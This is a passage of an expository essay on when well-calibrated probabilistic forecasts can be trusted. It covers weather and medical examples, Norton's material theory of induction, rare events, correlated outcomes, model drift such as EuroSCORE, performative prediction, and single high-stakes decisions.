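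Poincaré distinguishes these accidental errors from systematic ones, such as those from a metre rule that is too long. Repeating the measurement doesn't remove systematic errors. If the forecaster's model runs a degree too warm, the chance of more than 20°C is about 7% when she forecasts 16%, and her forecasts will stay too high however many she makes.

### Frequencies that change slowly

Averaging doesn't help if the average changes too fast. Suppose a forecaster sees 50 days of a certain kind each year and uses the past frequency of rain on such days as her forecast for the next year. That frequency is about 80% and rises by 1 percentage point a year.

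| Length of record | Typical error from luck | Error from being out of date | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.7 points | 1 point | 5.7 points |
| 4 years | 2.8 points | 2.5 points | 3.8 points |
| 10 years | 1.8 points | 5.5 points | 5.8 points |

Her best choice is a record of about four years. If the frequency moved by 10 points a year, no record would reduce her typical error much below 11 points. So frequencies can change, but only slowly compared with the time it takes to learn them. Forecasters can partly arrange this by choosing what to count. For example, Höltgen suggests that doctors put patients into categories large enough for them to believe the frequencies are stable.

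### Forecasts for situations that never repeat

Höltgen points out that a weather model whose inputs never repeat exactly may never issue the same forecast twice, so stable frequencies in repeated trials can't fully explain its calibration. Its calibration can instead depend on some structure in the relationship between measurements and outcomes.

Logistic regression, one of his examples, shows how this works. A simple version forecasts rain from the air pressure x alone:

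p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bx))).

The standard procedure chooses a and b to make the past record most probable. The forecasts for the days in the record then add up exactly to the number of wet days, even if every pressure reading is different. For the forecasts to stay calibrated on new days, the relationship between pressure and rain has to last. It also has to be gradual, so that a day at 1,003.2 hectopascals is a guide to one at 1,003.3. Poincaré also assumes gradual change when he draws a smooth curve near his measurements instead of a jagged one through every point. He argues that without a belief in continuity, nobody could derive a law from a finite number of observations.

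The European centre relies on another kind of structure when it forecasts the chance of rain from the share of its model runs that produce rain. The starting conditions of the runs represent the states the atmosphere might be in, given the measurements. Over many days, the forecasts will be roughly calibrated if the real atmosphere behaves like one more run, chosen the same way as the others. The weather doesn't have to repeat itself, as long as the runs keep representing the atmosphere equally well. If the starting conditions are too similar, the runs will agree too often and the forecasts will be too extreme.

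### How forecasters learn the right numbers

Even when the world makes simplified descriptions predictive, forecasters have to find the right numbers, and the feedback they get affects whether they do. Norton recounts in *The Material Theory of Induction* how American meteorologists used to adjust their forecasts to suit the scoring system. For example, a forecaster did best to announce the most probable temperature if the service counted only exact hits, and the median if it measured the average size of the errors.

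Brier predicted that a little experience with the score he designed would stop forecasters from expressing unjustified certainty, and that those without any skill would learn to forecast the base rate. If it rains on 20% of days, a forecaster who always says 20% scores 0.16, which is better than the 0.20 for always saying 0% (lower scores are better).

Forecasters can also sort days and choose probabilities as separate steps. Höltgen cites a 1963 paper by the meteorologist Frederick Sanders on forecasters who learned to sort similar weather situations into "categories of likelihood of occurrence" and then choose a calibrated forecast for each category. Sorting takes knowledge of the weather and makes the forecasts sharp, but forecasters can get the probabilities by counting past outcomes in each category. This may be why Sanders found that even inexperienced forecasters could be calibrated,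 except when they made extreme forecasts.

A forecaster whose probabilities have run too high usually can't tell which of them were wrong, so she lowers all her forecasts in similar situations. This helps only if the error is systematic. If it rains on 36 of 50 days marked 80%, the shortfall of 4 could easily be luck, since chance alone typically produces a difference of about 3. If it rains on 360 of 500 such days, the shortfall is 40 and chance typically produces a difference of only about 9, so she should change her forecasts. She can't do so coherently unless her earlier probabilities allowed for the error, a problem known as Dawid's recalibration paradox, but her forecasts will still improve if the error persists.

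Forecasters can also drop methods that fail. Suppose it rains on only 60% of the days when a method gives an 80% chance of rain. The chance of rain on at least 40 of the first 50 such days is about 0.2%, so the method is unlikely to seem accurate for long. The methods that people still use have mostly passed checks like this, which partly explains their good records.

### Norton's material theory of induction

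Different facts explain calibration in different fields. John Norton thinks that facts about the particular subject justify each inductive inference, and that no single principle is common to them all. He calls this the material theory of induction.

Norton compares two inferences of the same form: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all bismuth does; and some samples of wax melt at a certain temperature, so all wax does. Chemists accept the inference about bismuth after testing a few samples, because bismuth is an element and elements generally have uniform melting points. The inference about wax is fragile, because "wax" covers many different substances.

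Norton argues in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* that this dissolves Hume's problem, which was about how to justify a universal rule. But people also learned about elements by induction. The philosopher John Worrall objected that the chain of supporting facts has to end somewhere, and that it must include general claims, which particular observations can't establish by themselves. Thomas Kelly asked how anyone could make a first inductive inference, since a person who had observed only particular things wouldn't yet know the general fact needed to license it.

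Norton replies that she can adopt the general fact as a provisional hypothesis, but she must later find support for it or give up the inference. In a mature science, he argues, the results support one another in a dense network, so tracing their support doesn't lead to ever more general principles.

His main example is the conservation of energy. In a lecture in the winter of 1862–63, the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz went through falling weights, steam engines, chemical reactions and electric batteries. Each time, he found that capacity for work lost in one form reappeared in another. Separate experiments supported each finding. James Joule, for example, measured how much heat mechanical work produces.

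The network contains circles. For example, Einstein's E = mc² links the conservation of mass with the conservation of energy, so evidence for each supports the other. Norton thinks a circle is harmful only if it leads to a contradiction or leaves the matter undecided. He contrasts the network with bad rules that justify themselves, such as the rule followed by Wesley Salmon's crystal gazer, who consults his crystal ball to find out whether crystal gazing works.

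The method that reverses its forecasts on 1 January is a hard case for this reply. Someone could rewrite all of physics so that every law changes on that date. The parts of the rewritten physics would support one another as well as the parts of ours do, and every observation so far would fit both versions. Norton expects new evidence to settle such contests, but a forecaster has to choose before 1 January. His theory describes well how scientists defend particular inferences, but it is less convincing as an answer to someone who doubts the whole network.

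### Peden's proposal

In *Direct Inference in the Material Theory of Induction*, Peden (2018) proposes combining Norton's theory with direct inference, the rule Williams used to move from a claim about most samples to a claim about a particular sample. In *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, he shows how this combination could work and answers an objection by the philosopher Richard Dawid.

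The objection uses an imaginary experiment in which a tiny mass rests on top of a perfectly smooth dome with a special shape. Newton's laws allow the mass to start sliding at any moment and in any direction, and they give no probabilities. If it started after 16.8 seconds in every one of 20,000 trials, we would expect the same next time, but nothing in the physics would justify this. Norton answers that we should either suspect that the physics is incomplete or accept that we have no reason for the expectation.

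Peden justifies the inference with a fact about the trials. Their total number is finite, so more than 99% of all possible sets of 20,000 trials match the full set to within 1 percentage point. By direct inference, the observed set probably does too, and if so, the mass starts after 16.8 seconds in at least 99% of all trials. We would have to withdraw this conclusion if we learned that the sample was biased, for example because an assistant had recorded only the trials that fitted the pattern.

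Peden assumes that scientists already know which properties they can project from a sample, and so can exclude ones like "grue". If we assume that rain is such a property and "rainish" is not, direct inference no longer supports the reversing method's record as strongly as the 80/20 forecaster's. But that assumption comes from science, so the argument doesn't answer Hume, as Peden acknowledges. Like Campbell and Franklin, he also relies on our not knowing of any bias. Norton fears that such additions "create more problems than they solve".

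### What explanations based on induction can do

All these explanations rest on induction. We believe that players' speeds will vary smoothly because they have done so before, and that most deaths will be independent because most have been. Poincaré concedes that the belief in continuity would be difficult to prove strictly, although he thinks science would be impossible without it. Someone who doubts that the wheel will behave tomorrow as it did today can also doubt that the players' arms will.

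The explanations do reduce how much we have to assume. To expect about half red tomorrow, we only have to assume that the players' spin speeds will vary smoothly. Speeds can vary smoothly in countless ways, so the players don't have to spin as they did today.

They also help us judge which changes matter. From a record of 500 reds in 1,000 spins alone, a casino can't tell what to expect from a new croupier, a bent axle or a machine that spins the wheel. By Poincaré's argument, the new croupier should make almost no difference, the bent axle might make some, and the machine could make the old forecasts useless. By timing the spins and testing the axle, the casino can check for these problems before they show up in the results.

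## What a good track record cannot guarantee

Many people who rely on forecasts can check only the track record, whereas a casino can also time its roulette wheel's spins and test the axle. Even forecasts with a long, well-calibrated record can be seriously wrong.

### Rare events

Suppose an engineer gives each of 300 pumping stations a 0.1% chance of failing this year, and none fails. If her forecasts are right and the stations fail independently, the probability of this result is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. If the true chance is 1%, ten times her forecast, the probability is still 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). The record is evidence against 1%, but little evidence against 0.3%, which would produce it 41% of the time.

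One failure wouldn't settle the matter either. Exactly one failure in 300 has a probability of 22% if the true chance is 0.1% and 15% if it is 1%, so it would still slightly favour her forecast. Which chance is correct matters a great deal to an insurer. If it charges each of the 300 stations $10,000 for a policy that pays $10 million, it collects $3 million, but at a 1% failure rate it should expect claims of $30 million.

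Checking smaller probabilities takes many more cases. If the true chance of an event is q, the probability of not seeing it in n cases is about exp(−nq), which falls to 5% when n is about 3/q. Ruling out a tenfold error is also a very crude test. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a rule of thumb that checking a medical model requires at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome.

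| Forecast | Cases without the event that rule out ten times the forecast | Cases needed to expect 100 events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 300 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 3,000 | 1 million |
| 0.001% | 30,000 | 10 million |
| 0.0001% | 300,000 | 100 million |

With 300 stations and one forecast a year for each, the last row would take 1,000 years for the crude test alone.

The engineer can avoid some of this waiting by testing parts. If each station has two pumps that fail independently, and each pump breaks down in 3% of years, both break down in 0.09% of years. She can check the 3% with a few hundred tests, but the pumps may not fail independently, because a power cut could stop both.

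### Many forecasts, one shock

Every January for five years, a forecaster gives each of 100 firms a 90% chance of making a profit that year. In a normal year 95% of the firms make a profit, and in a recession 45% do. There is a recession in one year out of ten, so the forecasts are exactly right on average: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%.

There is a 59% chance that none of the five years has a recession (0.9⁵). About 475 of the 500 firms then make a profit, so she looks underconfident, while a rival who says 95% every time looks perfectly calibrated. Her result is 25 above the expected 450, but this shows only that there was no recession. If the 500 outcomes were independent, the same result would be strong evidence against her, because luck would typically produce a difference of only about 7.

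Statisticians measure the loss of evidence with a simple formula. If every pair among n outcomes has correlation ρ, their average is as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes. In this example ρ is 0.25, so 100 firms are worth about 3.9 independent ones, and the whole record of 500 forecasts is worth about 19. Her observed frequency will typically miss 90% by about 7 percentage points, instead of the 1.3 she would expect from 500 independent cases. Adding firms barely helps, since 1,000 firms a year are worth 4.0 independent ones.

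Dawid's theorem, which shows that a coherent forecaster must be confident of her own calibration, doesn't apply to her either, because she makes each year's 100 forecasts before learning any of the outcomes. She needs more years, and they have to be comparable. *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?* (Kim, 2024) argues that a machine can learn true probabilities from data that aren't independent, but only by assuming something like stationarity, meaning that the process behind the data stays the same over time.

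### When conditions change

Heart surgeons have long used a score called EuroSCORE to forecast whether a patient will die after an operation. According to *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*, researchers built it in 1999 from 14,781 patients at 128 centres in eight European countries. Surgeons confirmed that it worked on several other groups of patients, but its calibration later weakened.

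Van Calster and colleagues report what happened over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland:

| | Average forecast of death | Patients who died |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the period (2001) | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| End of the period (2011) | 7.6% | 2.8% |

The forecasts were already too high in 2001. By 2011 they implied 76 deaths per 1,000 patients, but the actual rate was 28 per 1,000. The patients had become older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, which pushed the forecasts up. Meanwhile, fewer patients died. Better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare may also have made surgeons more willing to operate on risky cases.

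The score still sorted patients well. Throughout the period, in about 80% of pairs made up of one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the patient who died. A hospital that checked only this figure would have missed the problem.

Smaller changes take longer to notice. Van Calster and colleagues also describe models for forecasting kidney injury that researchers fitted to patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003. By 2012 the share of patients with the injury had fallen from 7.7% to 6.2%, and every type of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, increasingly overstated the risk. Someone who kept forecasting 7.7% would have needed more than 1,000 new patients before the gap between the forecast and the observed rate was twice what chance typically produces.

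### Forecasts that alter what they predict

A forecast can change the conditions it was made under. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) calls this "performative prediction". For example, *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes an epidemic forecast that leads to drastic public health measures. If the measures work, the forecast looks wrong in hindsight.

A forecast can also make itself come true. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose the default rate is 10% plus half of the bank's forecast. The bank first forecasts 10%, and 15% of borrowers default. It raises its forecast to 15%, and 17.5% default. If it keeps setting its forecast to the last default rate, both approach 20%. At 20%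 the bank is perfectly calibrated, but half of the defaults result from its own forecast.

Perdomo and colleagues call such a resting point performatively stable, because retraining the model on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the penalty for errors is suitably smooth and curved, as squared error is, and small changes in the model have a small enough effect on the data. In the example, each round halves the remaining gap. If defaults rose by 1.2 points for every point of the forecast, retraining would drive the forecast up to 100%.

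Self-defeating forecasts look harder to calibrate. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing them can make them false. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts how Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied in 1954 with proofs that some forecasts can influence events and still be calibrated. None of the three showed how to find such forecasts.

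In Perdomo's method, a forecaster runs one of the algorithms that correct past errors for n rounds, while people react to her forecasts, and saves the rule she used in each round. For every new case, she then picks one of the saved rules at random. Her error on any finite list of suitable checks shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, however people react to the number she announces.

The traffic forecaster's drivers stay at home if she gives a jam a 50% chance or more, and otherwise they cause one. If she says 49.9% on a random half of the days and 50% on the rest, the roads jam only on the 49.9% days. Jams then occur on 50% of days, which nearly matches her average forecast of 49.95%. But she isn't calibrated at either level, because a jam follows every forecast of 49.9% and no forecast of 50%. The guarantee covers only checks that treat nearly equal forecasts in nearly the same way.

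Forecasts that pass these checks can still be almost as bad as possible. In Perdomo's example, the chance of an event depends on the forecast. It is 1 percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and 1 point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches between 50% and a number just above it is calibrated in the same sense, with a Brier score of about 0.25. If she always said 0%, the event would occur 1% of the time and her score would be 0.01. But aiming for a low score isn't safe either, because she could get the same score by always saying 100%, which would make the event almost certain. That would be terrible if the event were a bank failure.

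In medicine, acting on a forecast can hide its mistakes. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes a man in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His doctors expect a very poor recovery at best, so they and his family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. If the doctors were mistaken, nobody can find out. Suppose doctors gave 100 such patients no chance of recovery when five would have recovered with further treatment. If they withdrew treatment from all 100, all would die and the forecasts would look perfect.

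Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how often this might happen. They asked 38 experts to review the cases of 1,431 patients at one hospital who had died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. In 913 cases (64%), at least one expert thought the patient would have had at least a 1% chance of recovery with continued treatment. In 227 (16%), all the experts who reviewed the case thought so. The experts were judging what would have happened, and they knew that most of the patients they reviewed had died, so their opinions can't show how many would have lived.

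A forecast that prompts effective treatment has the opposite effect on the record. If a model gives a group of patients a 40% risk of a heart attack, and doctors respond with a drug that halves the risk, only 20% will have one, and the model will look badly calibrated because it was useful. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for a simple setting with two groups of patients. If a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, then each group's treatment either stayed the same or changed where the treatment made no difference. To find out whether a model helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving it to some randomly chosen caregivers and not others, then comparing how their patients fare.

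### Other groups, new questions and distant dates

Calibration on a whole set of forecasts can hide large errors on a small part of it. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on 1,000 days, and it rains on 800 of them. Fifty of the 1,000 days are foggy, and it rains on only 20 of those. On the other 950 days it rains 780 times, or 82% of the time, which is close enough to 80% that the difference could be chance. Someone who needs forecasts only for foggy days will find them 40 points too high. Multicalibration can remove such errors, but only for groups that someone has specified.

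The calibration of EuroSCORE II, which forecasts the risk of death after heart surgery, can vary between groups and places. The score was published in 2012 and based on 22,381 patients from 43 countries. *Clinical performances of the EuroSCORE II* reports that the average forecast at one centre was 3.51% and 3.65% of patients died, but among its low-risk patients the forecast was 1.29% and only 0.7% died. *Validation of EuroSCORE II in atrial fibrillation heart surgery patients* found 1.03 times as many deaths as the score forecast in a large surgical registry.

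*External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* covers 1,486 operations between January 2019 and February 2026 at a Latin American heart surgery centre 2,600 metres above sea level. The score had good results elsewhere, but here it forecast that 3.1% of patients would die, and 7.9% did. It was too low in every full year, by a factor of between 1.9 and 4.3. Altitude, the mix of patients or the care they received could each be responsible.

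To infer that calibration will hold on new cases, a person must also assume either that those cases are like a fresh draw from the population behind the record or that whatever sets them apart doesn't affect the errors. The reference class problem can make that population hard to identify.

This premise is hardest to support for a new kind of question, because there are no results to compare. Whatever a forecaster's record on elections, her 80% forecasts about a new technology could still come true at any frequency. Her record may still be some evidence of how well calibrated those forecasts are, since in a small experiment by Adams and Adams, people who practised on some tasks became better calibrated at another.

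One difficulty with distant dates is that small errors build up. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a war between two countries at 2% a year, and the true figure is 3%. Over one year she is off by 1 percentage point. Over 25 years, her figure implies a 40% chance of war, but the true chance is 53%. She would need nearly 800 independent one-year forecasts before the 1-point gap was twice as large as the gap luck alone typically produces.

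Direct evidence about calibration over decades is scarce, partly because results arrive slowly. Barbara Mellers and her colleagues could score 199 events after two years of the IARPA tournament, but none of those forecasts can have extended more than two years ahead. A record of 25-year forecasts takes at least 25 years to collect, and forecasts made in the same year may all depend on the same few shocks.

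The evidence on shorter horizons suggests caution. Rain forecasts from the Weather Bureau and The Weather Channel were both worse for later periods. *Beyond Thirty Days* describes a study of 10,033 heart surgery patients in which the calibration of the second EuroSCORE deteriorated after the first month. Its designers built it to forecast deaths in hospital, not five-year survival. The decline in performance also depends on the patient. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the score's ability to tell which dialysis patients would die fell from 0.78 for deaths around the operation to 0.67 at five years, but it held at 0.75 among other patients.

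### Single grave decisions

A patient may have to choose a cancer treatment only once in her life. If her doctor gives the treatment a 90% chance of success, it will either succeed or fail, so the forecast can't be calibrated on her case alone. Höltgen thinks that we should justify policies instead of single actions, and that nobody can count on calibration over a few high-stakes choices. He allows that past calibration still gives her some reason to expect success, even if a small one, and that a higher forecast gives her a stronger reason.

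Hoeffding's inequality is of little use to a single patient. For one case, it guarantees only that at most 88% of cases have an error at least 0.5 above the average. She can say much more if she is willing to assume that her case is a random draw from all the cases with a 90% forecast, because the treatment succeeds in 90% of those. On that assumption, she has as much reason to expect success as each of 1,000 patients in the same position, but she lacks the hospital's assurance that close to 900 of the treatments will succeed.

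In 1878 the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce held, in a passage that Höltgen quotes, that being logical requires us to care about everyone's fate and not only our own. If all 1,000 patients choose the treatment with a 90% chance of a cure over the one with 60%, about 300 more of them will be cured, so a patient who cares about all of them has a reason to follow that policy. But a patient who cares only about herself would surely also be wise to choose the 90% treatment, and Peirce's argument doesn't explain why.

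Another response is to be more cautious when the stakes are high and the decision won't be repeated. Suppose one treatment gives a patient ten more years for certain, and another gives her a 90% chance of twelve years and a 10% chance of immediate death. The second has the higher expected number of years, 10.8, so it is the better policy for a doctor who wants 100 such patients to live as many years as possible in total. But a single patient may reasonably refuse the risk.

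The philosopher Lara Buchak, whom Höltgen cites, developed a theory that permits this. It lets a person give extra weight to the worse outcomes, for example by squaring the probability of the better one. The patient then values the risky treatment at 0.9² × 12 = 9.7 years and chooses the safe one.

Höltgen suggests expressing such caution through interval forecasts. He calls a set of them calibrated if the number of events lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. If the doctor says "80% to 95%", the risky treatment offers between 9.6 and 11.4 years on average, and a cautious patient who goes by the lower figure will again choose the safe one. An interval of 0% to 100% is always calibrated but useless to her, so she wants a narrow one. An interval expresses the doctor's doubt about how often the treatment works, but it doesn't solve the problem of the single case,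 where the total is either 1 or 0 and neither lies between 0.80 and 0.95.

Many decision theorists think that expected utility applies to single choices as well. Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if she were maximising expected utility, for some probabilities and some utilities. The conditions concern individual choices, so the result doesn't depend on a choice being repeated. The theory also allows for caution, because the safe treatment can have the higher expected utility if the first few years matter more to the patient than the last two.

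One of Savage's conditions is that a result two options share shouldn't affect the choice between them. Someone who squares probabilities can violate it. Suppose a test has a 50% chance of showing that the patient's disease is mild, in which case either treatment gives her twelve years. Otherwise she faces the choice above. Before the test, the risky treatment gives her a 95% chance of twelve years, which she values at 0.95² × 12 ≈ 10.8. The safe treatment guarantees ten years with a 50% chance of two more, which she values at 10 + 0.5² × 2 = 10.5. So she plans to take the risky treatment, but switches to the safe one if the test shows that the disease isn't mild. Defenders of risk aversion can reply that she cares about the whole spread of possible results, and that the test changes it.

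Neither theory can show whether the 90% is right. Savage's conditions allow her to use almost any probabilities, as long as her choices are consistent with each other. She still has to decide whether to believe her doctor's number, and her best evidence is how the treatment has worked for other patients.
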